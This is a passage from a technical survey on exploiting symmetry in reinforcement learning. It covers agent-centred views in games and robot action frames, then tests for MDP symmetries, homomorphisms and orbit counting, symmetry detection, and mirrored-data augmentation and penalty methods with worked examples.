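If the turned picture hid the compass direction, every test level would look like some training level, and the agents should have won nearly all of them. They didn't, so something may still have revealed the direction, though the researchers don't identify what. The results also varied widely between agents (the 70.5% has a standard deviation of about 10 points), so the gap between turning alone and all three changes together may mean little.

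### When turning the picture hurts

The other games had only five training levels each, and the best view differed between them. In Zelda, which adds walls and enemies, combining all three changes won 22% of the 45 test levels, and no other setup won more than 6%. In Discrete Solarfox, a spaceship that never stops moving collects diamonds and avoids bullets and the edges of the screen. Centring raised the test score from 49% to 86%, while turning the picture lowered it in every paired comparison. Turning without centring did very badly, even on the training levels. Ye and colleagues think the agent mainly needs the ship's distance from other things, and that turning made this harder to extract.

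No view worked in Boulderdash, where the agent must collect ten diamonds before it leaves but cannot see how many it has. Changing the frame doesn't give it that count. The paper's conclusion stresses the importance of all three changes, but its results better support choosing the view game by game.

Derstroff and colleagues returned to centring six years later with stronger networks. Their agents receive a list of objects with positions and velocities, given either in screen coordinates or relative to the player. Over 13 Atari games, centring raised the score of a transformer (a network that handles the objects as a set) from 0.54 to 1.10, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. It raised a simpler network's score from 0.62 to 0.77. When the researchers shifted the whole game within the frame, the transformer with screen coordinates lost half its score, while the centred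 one lost almost nothing.

These Atari agents have no heading, so the results cover only shifts. A few games account for much of the gap. In Asterix the average score rose from about 11,000 to 214,000. In Pong it fell from 18 to 13, and the researchers suggest that the agent may need the paddle's position on the screen, though they want more data before concluding this.

To test rotations, they built Tag, a game in which a player with a heading chases a fleeing target among five distractors. Transformer agents made 1.8 catches in 500 steps when given absolute coordinates and 22.4 when given coordinates relative to the player's position and heading. Measuring coordinates from other objects instead gave 20.7 catches with the target as the origin, 1.4 with a fixed landmark and 0.7 with a random distractor.

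The landmark result matters because the proof about shifts and rotations holds for any origin. Measuring from a landmark protects the agent just as well if the whole arena moves. But the arena stays in place, so distances from a fixed landmark are absolute coordinates with a constant subtracted. The agent benefited because "target two units ahead" kept recurring as the same input, which happens only when the origin is something whose position matters to the decision.

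### Frames for robot arms

For a robot arm, the designer has to choose a point of view both for what the robot sees and for how its movements are described. A fixed camera gives an absolute view, while a camera on the gripper, the arm's hand, gives a view that moves and turns with the arm. *SymmGrid* (Everett, Gunter and colleagues, 2026) copies a robot's experience as if everything had happened a few centimetres to one side. The method can reuse the gripper camera's image unchanged, but it has to warp the fixed camera's image to show what that camera would have seen.

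Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Incorporating Symmetry in Diffusion Policy*, prove that a gripper camera makes a policy respect every shift and rotation in space, as long as the policy describes its movements in the gripper's frame. If the robot and the objects move together, the image and the movement in that frame stay the same. The proof assumes that the policy doesn't receive the gripper's absolute position. Their policy does receive it, because the information is useful, so the symmetry holds only approximately. In 12 simulated tasks with 100 demonstrations each, movements relative to the gripper's current pose beat absolute ones on 10, and the average gain was 5.9 percentage points. With an added external camera, the average gain was 7.4 points.

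Wang and colleagues also tried describing each step relative to the one before it. This has the same symmetry in theory but scored 2.9 points below absolute movements. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason. Modern policies plan a whole sequence of movements at once. If each movement is measured from the previous one, errors add up along the sequence, whereas they stay separate if every movement is measured from the same pose. In more than 13,000 trials on real robots, Feng, Zheng and colleagues found that movements relative to the robot's current state consistently beat absolute ones. For one type of policy, the average score rose from 69.0 to 89.6.

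The best relative frame seems to depend on which camera matters most for the task. Gao, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation*, compared the gripper's frame with the robot's own on three tasks, with 20 trials each. The gripper's frame did better for picking up a pen (19 successes against 17), where the wrist camera captures the most, and for picking things up from the ground (19 against 16), where the head camera moves a lot. The robot's frame did better for moving a box under a steady head camera (19 against 17). Each gap of two or three trials is weak evidence on its own, but the results fit the researchers' explanation that the relation between image and movement should stay stable.

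Builders of large robot models haven't agreed on which frame to use. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) expresses the gripper's movements in the camera's frame, so similar-looking movements get similar numbers on different robots. *Pixel* (2026) uses a shared frame near the robot's base and resets it at the start of each planned sequence. All of these frames help learning carry over across shifts or rotations to some degree, but none connects a left-handed grasp with a right-handed one.

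### What a narrower view leaves out

Cropping avoids the longer input that centring needs, but the agent can no longer see distant cells. With only the eight surrounding cells in view, the goal is out of sight in 76% of the 2,400 states. An agent at (3, 3) sees the same bare floor whether the goal is at (1, 1) or (5, 5), although the best moves are opposite. Without memory, it has to behave the same way in both cases.

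The robots show a similar loss. In Wang and colleagues' multi-stage Coffee Preparation task, the gripper camera alone succeeded 30.7% of the time, against 80.0% with the external camera as well. On the other 11 tasks, the gripper camera alone was slightly ahead on average, 48.2% to 46.6%, so an average over tasks can hide the one task for which a narrow view is wrong. *Deictic Image Maps* (2018), which gave a robot arm only a patch of the image around each possible movement, describes the same weakness. It proposes, but does not test, a patch that shows the wider scene at lower resolution.

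*The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (Finney, Gardiol and colleagues, 2002) reports an early negative result that shows the problem. A simulated agent had to pick up a green block after removing whatever was on top of it. One version of the agent received the full scene, with an arbitrary name for every block. The others received "deictic" descriptions, which identify things by their relation to the agent, such as the block it is looking at. The deictic descriptions cut the number of possible observations from roughly 10 billion to 512 in the smallest version, so the researchers expected faster learning. But the deictic agents learned worse, and they fell further behind when the researchers added another block.

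One cause was exploration, because a random action could move the agent's attention to another block and make it lose its place. When the researchers changed the actions so that this mattered less, the deictic agents learned about as fast as the others. The other cause, which was harder to remove, was the agent's limited view. An agent looking at a red block can't see whether that block sits on the green one. If it has just looked up from the green block, it can tell from its recent history. But if it was looking at the table and then jumped to "a red block", no amount of history is enough to identify the block. Even where history helps, it mainly helps an agent that already behaves sensibly, and a beginner doesn't. Finney and colleagues changed both the naming and how much the agent could see, so their result counts more against narrow views than against agent-relative coordinates themselves.

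An absolute frame is sometimes the right choice. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) studied agents that navigate buildings without sight. In unfamiliar buildings, with positions measured from the starting point, they learned to follow walls. An agent that trained and ran in one building, using that building's own coordinates, learned nearly perfect shortest paths. The two setups differed in both the building's familiarity and the coordinates, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but memorising a building is a good strategy for an agent that will only ever work there.

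In a heading-aligned view, the agent also cannot tell which way is down. Boulders in Boulderdash fall towards the bottom of the screen, which could be on any side of a turned picture. A steady wind or a one-way street causes the same problem. The simple fix is to give the agent its compass heading as an extra input, but the character's pixels leaked this same information in Simple Zelda. A designer who adds it should put the goals on every side during training, or the agent may again learn to go left instead of to the key.

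## Deciding which symmetries the task has

Rotating the image in Boulderdash hides which way the boulders fall, but in Charniak's room it hides nothing that matters. This difference comes from the tasks, not the agents, so a designer can look for it before training by checking whether rotation changes the rewards or the transition probabilities.

### The test

A candidate symmetry g consists of two maps, one for states and one for actions. Write gs for the transformed state and ga for the transformed action. Then g is a symmetry of the task if, for every state s, action a and next state s′,

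R(s, a) = R(gs, ga)

P(s′ | s, a) = P(gs′ | gs, ga)

where R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. Both maps must also be one-to-one, so that g can be undone. In words, the transformed move must pay the same as the original and lead to the transformed outcome with the same probability.

The bump at (2, 5) is consistent with left-right symmetry, because it and its mirror image at (2, 1) both give zero reward and leave the agent in place. Now suppose a wind pushes the agent one cell to the right after one move in ten. From (3, 3), "up" sometimes ends at (2, 4). If the task were still symmetric, "up" would also sometimes end at (2, 2), but it never does. This one counterexample is enough to rule out the symmetry.

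If two transformations pass the test, so does their combination, because neither changes R or P. The inverse of a passing transformation also passes, so the transformations that pass form a group. For the square, a designer only has to check a quarter turn and one mirror, since the other six of its eight symmetries are combinations of those two.

### Why the best values are symmetric too

Symmetric tasks, as noted earlier, have at least one equivariant optimal policy. Zinkevich and Balch (2001), in *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications*, proved this together with a matching fact about values: the optimal value function has the same symmetry as the task. The argument takes only a few lines. One can compute the optimal action values by starting with Q₀ = 0 everywhere and applying the Bellman update over and over:

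Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Qₖ(s′, a′)

Q₀ is invariant because it is zero everywhere. Suppose Qₖ is invariant too, and work out the next round for the transformed pair:

Qₖ₊₁(gs, ga) = R(gs, ga) + γ Σ_s′ P(gs′ | gs, ga) max_a′ Qₖ(gs′, ga′)

The sum can run over gs′ instead of s′ because g reaches every state exactly once. The same goes for the actions in the maximum. The two conditions of the test now remove g from R and P, and the invariance of Qₖ removes it from the last term, which leaves Qₖ₊₁(s, a). Q is therefore invariant after every round, and so is the limit, Q\*. A policy that chooses evenly among the actions with the highest Q\* is both optimal and equivariant. This argument applies to a single agent, and two agents that have to make way for each other may do badly if they behave symmetrically.

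### A smaller task with the same answers

If all eight versions of a situation have the same best values, it should be enough to solve one and translate the answer. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, made this precise with the MDP homomorphism, which maps a task onto another, usually smaller one. A state map f sends each state s to a state f(s) of the smaller task. For each s, an action map g_s sends the actions available there to the actions available in f(s). The maps must satisfy

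R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)

P′(f(s′) | f(s), g_s(a)) = Σ P(s″ | s, a), summed over every s″ with f(s″) = f(s′)

where R′ and P′ belong to the smaller task. A symmetry rearranges a task's states one for one. A homomorphism may send several states to the same place, which is why the second condition adds up probabilities.

Ravindran and Barto illustrate this with a 5-by-5 grid whose goal is in the top right corner. The grid is symmetric about the diagonal through the goal, so moving right from a cell below the diagonal is equivalent to moving up from its mirror image above. The smaller task keeps one cell from each mirrored pair, which leaves 15 of the 25 states. Ravindran and Barto prove that every state-action pair has the same optimal value as its counterpart in the smaller task, and that an optimal policy for the smaller task gives one for the original. Where several actions have merged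 into one, the original task's policy splits the merged action's probability equally among them. On the diagonal, up and right merge, so if the smaller task's policy always takes the merged action, the original task's policy goes up half the time and right half the time.

When the merged states are the orbits of a group, the smaller task is the quotient task. Ravindran and Barto show that orbits always meet the two conditions, so Charniak's 600 states can shrink to 85. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, in *Efficiently Exploiting Symmetries in Real Time Dynamic Programming*, describe an algorithm that builds the quotient without listing the whole task. It explores outwards from a starting state and skips any state-action pair equivalent to one it already has. It works with any subgroup of the task's symmetries, so a designer who has spotted only one mirror symmetry can still use it.

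Some valid groupings do not come from a symmetry. Ravindran's *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2004) gives two tasks that reduce to the same smallest version, although only one has a symmetry other than the trivial one, which changes nothing.

The idea of shrinking a task this way goes back to Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997), but their rule keeps the names of the actions fixed. It groups two states together if each named action has the same probability of leading from either state to every other group. Such a grouping is called a stochastic bisimulation. It works well on a grid whose top row is all goals. From any cell below that row, "up" brings the agent one step closer to a goal, and "left" and "right" never change the distance, so each row collapses into one state.

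Bisimulation can't group the wall state at (2, 5) with its mirror image, though, because states in one group must agree on every named action. "Right" runs into the wall at (2, 5) but is one of the best moves in the mirrored scene. Ravindran and Barto require only that each action in one state has some equivalent action in the other, so "right" at one wall can match "left" at the other. *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes* (Joosten, 2021) makes the same point about tic-tac-toe and Go, whose boards have obvious rotations and mirrors that bisimulation can't use because of how the actions are named.

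### Counting orbits in a 3-by-3 room

A small room has nine open cells, numbered (1, 1) to (3, 3), with the goal at (2, 2), and the agent has its usual four moves. Including the goal cell, there are 9 × 4 = 36 state-action pairs. All eight rotations and reflections of the room pass the test, and they divide the pairs into six orbits. The values below use γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

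| Agent's cell | Move | Pairs in the orbit | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a side | into the wall | 4 | 0.9 |
| Middle of a side | to the goal | 4 | 1 |
| Middle of a side | along the wall to a corner | 8 | 0.81 |
| Corner | into a wall | 8 | 0.81 |
| Corner | along a wall | 8 | 0.9 |
| Centre (game over) | any | 4 | 0 |

Moving right from (2, 3) bumps the agent into the middle of the right-hand wall. This bump shares an orbit with the bumps at the middle of the other three walls, so an agent that respects all eight symmetries can learn to avoid one of them and apply the lesson to all four. The lesson doesn't carry over to bumps in the corners, which form a separate orbit because no rotation or reflection turns the middle of a side into a corner.

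State-action pairs in different orbits can have the same value. Stepping from a side into a corner and bumping into a wall in a corner both give no reward and leave the agent in a corner. Ravindran and Barto count such pairs as equivalent too, although no transformation of the room maps one to the other.

A quicker way to count the orbits, which also works for smaller groups, is to average the number of pairs that each transformation in the group leaves unchanged. Doing nothing leaves all 36 pairs unchanged. The left-right mirror leaves 6 unchanged, which are the moves up and down in the three cells of the middle column, and the up-down mirror also leaves 6 unchanged. The turns and the diagonal mirrors leave none unchanged. The average, and so the number of orbits, is (36 + 6 + 6) / 8 = 6.

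If the goal is always in the corner (1, 1), any transformation that moves that corner fails the reward condition, because it turns a rewarded move into an unrewarded one. That leaves two of the eight transformations, doing nothing and reflecting across the diagonal through the goal, so the number of orbits rises to (36 + 0) / 2 = 18. If the goal is always in the middle of a side, two transformations also remain, but the reflection is left-right or up-down, so there are (36 + 6) / 2 = 21 orbits.

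With the goal in the corner, the left and right walls are no longer symmetric. The bump at (2, 3), worth 0.729, now shares an orbit with the bump from moving down into the bottom wall at (3, 2). The bump at (2, 1), next to the goal, is worth 0.9. Bumping is a mistake at both the left and right walls, so a lesson about avoiding walls would still be useful at both. But a symmetry has to preserve the value of every action, not only which action is bad.

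The same reasoning applies to tasks with no geometry. In the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, Narayanamurthy and Ravindran chose the goal to control which symmetries the puzzle had. If the player may finish on any peg, all six ways of rearranging the pegs are symmetries. If the player must finish on peg 1 or peg 2, the only useful rearrangement left is to swap those two.

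### What the state includes

The corner goal removed six of the room's eight symmetries because it was a fixed part of the room. In Charniak's room the goal varies from game to game and is part of the state, so each of the eight transformations moves the goal along with the agent, and all eight are symmetries of the task. If we also make the goal part of the state in the 3-by-3 room, there are 9 × 9 × 4 = 324 state-action pairs in 45 orbits. This is the sum of the earlier counts, 6 + 18 + 21, because the eight transformations can move any goal to the centre, to one chosen corner or to the middle of one chosen side.

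Suppose a robot has to fetch a puck, similar to an example from Zinkevich and Balch. The puck lies at a fixed spot on an open floor, and the state is just the robot's position. Rotating the robot's position about the puck is a symmetry, and so is reflecting it across a line through the puck. Shifting it sideways is not, because a robot that was next to the puck ends up somewhere else. If the state also includes the puck's position, the shift moves both and is a symmetry.

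If the puck can slide, the state also needs its velocity, and the state map has to transform that velocity. A shift leaves the velocity unchanged, while a left-right mirror reverses its sideways part. Without the velocity, the test has no definite answer, because the puck's next position depends on something that isn't in the state. The recorded transitions then depend on how they were collected. If a person always pushed the puck left, the records would show it drifting left with nothing in the state to explain it, and the mirror would fail the test even though the floor and the puck are symmetric.

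### Checking a candidate by hand

The first step is to write out both maps in full, with a rule for every number the agent receives and every number it controls. It then helps to check the reward, dynamics, body and sensors separately, because any one of them can break a symmetry that the other three preserve.

| Check | What to compare | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Every payment and penalty before and after the transformation | A goal that stays in one corner |
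| Dynamics | Where the transformed move leads, and how often | A reset to one fixed position |
| Body | Whether the agent can carry out the transformed move equally well | A robot with a weaker left motor |
| Sensors | Whether the input changes the way the state map assumes | A camera that looks at the table from an angle |

A symmetry that fails only the reward check can sometimes be recovered. Designers often add bonuses to speed up learning, commonly of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a number assigned to each state. Joosten builds on a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues that such bonuses leave the optimal policies unchanged. Suppose that in the 3-by-3 room with the goal in the centre, Φ is 1 in the left-hand column and 0 elsewhere. Moving left from (1, 2) now earns an extra reward of 0.9, while its mirror image, moving right from (1, 2), earns nothing extra. The mirror symmetry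 fails the reward check, but passes again once the designer removes the bonus. Joosten also adds a bonus to reveal a symmetry that the original rewards obscure, in the problem of a newsvendor who decides every day how many papers to stock.

The reset in the table comes from a simplified soccer game in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* (Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, 2008). An attacker tries to take the ball past a defender who moves at random, on a small pitch that looks symmetric about its long centre line. The game lacked the mirror symmetry they expected because it resets to one particular position when the attacker runs into the defender. For the symmetry to hold, the mirrored collision would have to reset to the mirrored position. When they changed the reset to choose between the two positions with equal probability, the symmetry held.

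Even when the physics is perfectly symmetric, the sensors need a separate check. In Simple Zelda, the character's pixels still revealed the compass direction after the picture had been rotated. Lin, Rojas and Au (2025), in *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation*, point out that an ordinary camera image doesn't simply shift when an object moves closer, because the object also looks larger. They rebuild the scene from measured 3D points and project it along parallel lines, which keeps the object's size constant. For their surgical robot, whose camera didn't look straight down, they left out rotations because it was unclear how to apply them.

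Lin and colleagues also include the starting states in their conditions. If the agent sees the whole state, where episodes begin has no effect on the optimal policy. If it sees only part of the state, its best guess about the rest depends on where episodes tend to start, so a one-sided set of starts can make a one-sided policy optimal.

After these checks, the designer tests the symmetry on real transitions by transforming recorded moves, carrying them out in the simulator and comparing the results. One clear mismatch rules out the symmetry in a deterministic task, but a random task requires many repetitions. In an example of Ravindran's, moving right succeeds 90% of the time and moving up 80%. With 100 tries of each, the standard error of the difference is 5 percentage points, so the true gap of 10 points is only two standard errors and the designer could easily miss it.

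If some transformations fail, the designer keeps those that pass. The passing transformations must form a group, so the designer can also use them to check the tests. For example, if the left-right and up-down mirrors both pass but the half turn fails, one of the tests has gone wrong, because the half turn is one mirror followed by the other.

### Testing a candidate on recorded data

Sometimes the designer has only a fixed set of recorded transitions and no simulator. In *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes*, Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2021) let a person propose a symmetry, then test it by transforming every recorded transition and calculating what share of the results resemble transitions already in the data. If the share exceeds a chosen threshold, they accept the symmetry and add the transformed transitions to the data.

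In a discrete task, a transformed transition looks like the recorded data if the data contain the same transition. In a continuous task, the method trains a network to estimate how densely the recorded transitions fill the space of possible transitions. A transformed transition then looks like the data if its estimated density is higher than that of the sparsest tenth of the recorded transitions.

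They tried this on CartPole and on Acrobot, in which the agent swings up two linked poles by applying torque at the joint between them. Each run used 1,000 transitions from an agent taking random actions, and each score is the average of five runs.

| Task | Proposed transformation | Preserves the motion? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Reverse the whole state and the force | Yes | 0.80 |
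| CartPole | Shift the cart sideways | Yes | 0.25 |
| CartPole | Reverse only the force | No | 0.00 |
| Acrobot | Reverse the angles, angular velocities and torque | Yes | 0.86 |
| Acrobot | Reverse only the torque | No | 0.35 |

No single threshold classifies all five cases correctly, since a false symmetry in Acrobot scored higher than a true one in CartPole. Angelotti and colleagues explain that a transformation that changes only a small part of the description leaves each transition close to where it was, so its copies look plausible even when they are wrong. Adding copies from a false symmetry generally made their learned models worse. The method also checks only the motion, not the reward. The CartPole track has ends, so a sideways shift that preserves the motion can still move the cart from a safe position to a losing one.

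The method has a more basic problem with the two walls. If the recorded agent has only ever been to the right-hand wall, the data contain no mirrored bumps at the left-hand wall, and the method counts their absence against the mirror. But a designer would most want to use the mirror when the data are one-sided. On a 100-by-100 grid, true symmetries scored only 0.4 to 0.6 for a similar reason, although the false ones all scored 0. It would be better to count a transformed transition as a failure only if the agent tried the same move in the same state and got a different result. If the agent never tried those moves, the designer can collect a few transitions on the neglected side. Confirming a mirror there takes far less data than learning everything twice.

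### Searching for symmetries nobody has proposed

A program can look for all the symmetries of a small task if it has a complete description of the task. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran proved that finding them is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from their labels. The program they used can take exponential time, but it is fast on most networks.

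Their method turns every state into a point and every transition into an arrow. It labels each arrow with the probabilities and rewards of the actions that produce it, sorted by size so that the names of the actions don't matter. It passes this graph to NAutY, a standard graph-isomorphism program, and recovers the action maps from the result. On a square grid with goals in two opposite corners, it found all four symmetries. The search took almost half of the time saved by solving the smaller task, but the method could still solve a grid twice as large in the same time.

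In the soccer game, the search also found symmetries that its designers hadn't thought of. Next to the northern wall, moving north has the same effect as staying put, so swapping those two actions in that one state is a symmetry. But on an 11-by-10 pitch, which has about 12,000 states, the network became too large for NAutY. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran suggest searching a small version of a task for symmetries and trying them on the larger one, where the designer would still have to test them.

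Groups of state-action pairs that can be merged are easier to find than symmetries, because a search for symmetries must match every state with its mirror image. Ravindran and Barto's method starts by grouping pairs with the same reward, then splits any group whose members have different chances of reaching some other group, until no group needs splitting. This can still take as long as solving the original task, which limits the method to tasks with a convenient structure.

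A learning agent usually has no complete description of its task to search for symmetries. *Symmetry Learning for Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahajan and Tulabandhula, 2017) presents a method that infers symmetric state-action pairs from rewards while the agent learns. For each pair, the agent records the sequences of rewards that followed it, typically up to five steps long. Two pairs whose sequences overlap enough count as symmetric, and a penalty pushes the network to give them the same value. The method doesn't depend on the names of the actions, so it can match "left" in one CartPole state with "right" in its mirror image. On small grids, agents using it reached the optimal policy in 31 to 54 episodes, compared with 136 to 275 without it. In CartPole, it raised the average score from 103 to 263 with one typical group of settings.

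Mahajan and Tulabandhula prove that with enough episodes, symmetric pairs will always look similar, but pairs that look similar may not be symmetric. In Charniak's room the only reward comes at the goal, so almost every short sequence from a distant cell is a string of zeros, and unrelated pairs would match. Mahajan and Tulabandhula recommend adding bonuses of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to make the sequences more distinctive, and their grid experiments used bonuses based on the distance to the goal. Choosing such a bonus requires the designer to know something about the task already, and a bonus that breaks one of the symmetries would also hide it from the search.

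### Moving objects independently

All the transformations so far change the whole scene at once. But until a robot arm's gripper touches the block it is reaching for, the arm could approach from almost any direction without affecting the block. Lin and colleagues use this freedom to turn one recorded attempt into many.

Suppose the block starts 2 cm to the right of the gripper, and the recorded gripper closes the gap with two 1 cm moves to the right. Replace the first move with 1 cm upwards. For the gripper still to arrive at the block, the block must have started 1 cm to the right and 1 cm up. In general, if pₜ is the block's position relative to the gripper at step t, the altered position is

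p̄ₜ = pₜ + Δ Σⱼ (āⱼ − aⱼ)

where aⱼ are the recorded moves, āⱼ the new ones, Δ the length of a full move, and the sum runs from step t to the last step before contact. In the example, (2, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (1, 1), which is where the block has to be.

Lin and colleagues choose the new moves separately at each step, by rotating and shortening the recorded ones and adding noise to the gripper's rotation. The positions follow from the formula, so they construct the altered attempt backwards from the moment of contact. They change nothing after contact, because whether a block slips or stays in the gripper depends on details they don't know, such as friction. The attempt therefore ends as the original did and earns the same reward.

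This is a looser kind of symmetry than the one in Zinkevich and Balch's theorem. If the gripper can move up to 1 cm along each axis at once, it can reach a block at (1, 1) in one diagonal move but needs two moves to reach one at (2, 0). The two starting positions therefore have different optimal values, even though the altered record accurately describes what would happen. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning can still use the altered record, because they can learn from any accurate record, even one in which the agent took a detour. Training a robot to imitate the altered moves would be riskier, because they may not be the best ones.

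In simulation, Lin and colleagues tested the method on pulling a block, picking one up and opening a drawer. The robot had two demonstrations per task, and the method made six altered copies of each. Average success was about 25%, 45% and 40% higher than for a strong baseline with built-in rotational symmetry, and matched the baseline's success with 80 demonstrations. Their agent also used the parallel-line images, but these alone made little difference to the final success rate, so most of the gain came from the altered copies.

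For a surgical robot that picks up needles and other small objects, they made 200 altered copies of each of ten demonstrations, which raised success in simulation from about 10% to about 50%. They then tested the controllers on a real robot without further training, giving each 20 attempts at picking up a needle. The controller trained with the altered copies succeeded 14 times and the one trained without them 3 times. A controller trained on 1,000 demonstrations also succeeded 14 times, but took 116 hours to train instead of 48.

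The method depends on knowing when contact begins. Lin and colleagues used the gripper's height in one set of tasks and a fixed number of steps in the other. The method also assumes that the arm moves exactly as commanded before contact, and that each attempt has one stretch of free movement followed by one stretch of contact. A task in which the robot picks something up, carries it and puts it down would need several such stretches, which they haven't yet tried.

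## Making the agent respect a symmetry

Once a transformation has passed the test, the designer has to make the agent respect it, using one of the four methods named at the start. The left-right mirror is enough to show how each method works. It turns the earlier example, a bump at (2, 5) with the goal at (4, 4), into a bump at (2, 1) with the goal at (4, 2).

### Storing mirrored copies

For every stored transition (s, a, r, s′), symmetry augmentation adds the copy (gs, ga, r, gs′). For the bump, the copy has both the picture and the move flipped.

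Suppose the agent uses Q-learning, all its estimates start at 1, and the step size η is 0.5. The original record changes the estimate for "right" at (2, 5) to

1 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1) = 0.95

and the copy does the same for "left" at (2, 1). The other three moves still stand at 1 in both places, so the agent now avoids both walls after touching one.

The copy is valid because the Q-learning update uses only the reward and next state that follow from a given state and move. The test guarantees that ga in gs leads to r and gs′ exactly as often as a in s leads to r and s′. Who chose the move, and how often, doesn't matter because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning its target takes the maximum over the next moves, whatever the agent does next. The copies don't conflict with the originals, since the best action values have the same symmetry.

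The mirror line can lie anywhere. *Deep deterministic policy gradient with symmetric data augmentation* (2024) trains an off-policy controller for an aircraft and mirrors the aircraft's states about a reference state x\*, so x becomes 2x\* − x and the control changes sign. The same rule with x\* = 3 mirrors Charniak's grid, moving column c to column 6 − c.

Zhen and colleagues go further in their version for soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method for continuous actions. They compute one target from the real next state and another from its mirror image, then train the estimates for both (s, a) and (gs, ga) towards the average. If the two targets are 0.70 and 0.78, both estimates move towards 0.74. They don't change how the policy is trained, because it learns from these estimates and picks up the symmetry from them.

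### Copies that the policy never chose

REINFORCE can't use copies so freely because it is an on-policy method, meaning it assumes the current policy chose the moves it learns from. Moves the policy makes often get many small updates, and rare moves get a few large ones. These balance only if each move appears as often as the policy would choose it.

Suppose every episode returns −1 whatever the agent does. At the right-hand wall the agent steps left 40% of the time, but at the left-hand wall it makes the mirrored move, stepping right, only 20% of the time. When the agent learns from its own visits to the left-hand wall, with a step size of 1, the logit of "right" falls by 0.8 on 20% of visits and rises by 0.2 on the other 80%, so on average it doesn't change. In mirrored copies of visits to the right-hand wall, "right" appears 40% of the time, so the logit falls by 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2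 = 0.2 on average. The copies therefore make the agent's behaviour at the two walls less alike. If every episode returned +1, they would make it more alike, but in neither case does the agent learn which move is better. Subtracting a baseline removes this drift, because equal returns then give a signal of zero, but "right" still appears in 40% of the copies when the agent would choose it only 20% of the time.

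The problem takes a different form in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method that makes several updates on each batch of experience. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that collected the batch. PPO corrects for this by weighting each sample by the ratio

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

so that a move counts for more if the new policy is likelier to make it, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. PPO then maximises

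min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where A is the advantage, meaning how much better the move is than the policy's average from that state. The clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. The correction covers only small changes. PPO remains on-policy, and *Equivariant Ensembles and Regularization for Reinforcement Learning in Map-based Path Planning* (2024) notes that it can train only on data that its previous policy gathered.

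Suppose a designer adds mirrored copies to the batch and treats them like any other sample. At the right-hand wall, the old policy stepped left, a good move, with probability 0.6. At the left-hand wall, it would have stepped right with probability 0.02, so the mirrored copy's ratio has 0.02 in the denominator. That ratio reaches its limit of 1.2 when the new policy's probability of stepping right there is only 0.024, and from then on the copy has no effect.

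Copies of bad moves do more damage. Suppose the old policy gave a copied bump a probability of 0.001, and other updates have since raised it to 0.02, so the ratio is 20. PPO takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped quantities, so the clip has no effect when the advantage is negative and the ratio has grown. This copy therefore affects the network about as much as 20 ordinary samples.

*Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* reports instability of this kind on CartPole, caused by very low probabilities for the copied actions. Its remedy is to change the denominator. A copy is exactly what a mirror-image agent would have gathered, and that agent would have made the mirrored move as often as the real agent made the original. The ratio should therefore be

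ρ = π_new(ga | gs) / π_old(a | s)

and the copy should keep the original's advantage. The ratio for the good move now starts at 0.02 / 0.6, or about 0.03, and the copy keeps raising the probability until it nears 0.72. If the real agent made the original bump with probability 0.1, the ratio for the copied bump is 0.2 instead of 20.

The new ratio still leaves out how often each policy visits the state. PPO ignores this for ordinary samples because successive policies are similar. For copies, ignoring it is safe only if the agent already behaves much like its mirror image. An agent with small initial weights starts out this way because all its outputs are near zero. In the paper's CartPole runs, larger initial weights led to lower returns and less symmetric policies.

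Su, Huang and colleagues (2024) take the same precaution with walking robots in *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control*, starting the policy with average outputs of zero. They also add a mirrored copy of each sample to every small batch after drawing it from the store, so every update uses originals and copies in equal numbers. A nearly symmetric policy should stay nearly symmetric after such an update.

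It is less clear how much an inexact ratio matters in practice. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) tested the ratio and the clip separately while training language models. Removing the ratio's correction biases the updates but had little effect, while removing the clip made training unstable. The training samples came from a recent version of the policy, though, and a mirrored copy of a sample can be much further from anything the policy would do.

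### Penalising the difference

A designer can also leave the data alone and add a term to the training objective. With L for the usual objective, which training minimises, the new one is

L + w Σ_g ‖ gπ(s) − π(gs) ‖²

Here π(s) is the list of move probabilities, or a robot's motor commands, and gπ(s) is the same list with the moves transformed. The weight w sets how much symmetry matters relative to reward.

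After its one bump at the right-hand wall, the agent with four wall flags steps right there with probability 0.109 and makes each other move with probability 0.297. Mirroring these probabilities gives 0.109 for left and 0.297 for each other move, but at the left-hand wall the policy still gives every move 0.25. The probabilities differ by 0.141 for left and 0.047 for each other move, so the penalty is 0.141² + 3 × 0.047², or about 0.026.

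Training can reduce the penalty by making the agent step left less often at the left-hand wall, which is what the designer wants. But the penalty also falls if the agent unlearns its lesson at the right-hand wall. If the gradient flows through both terms, each policy moves toward the other. Implementations therefore usually treat gπ(s) as a fixed label, according to *Symmetry Considerations*, so that only the policy in the mirrored scene changes. The agent then applies what it learned at the right-hand wall to the left-hand wall, which it hasn't visited.

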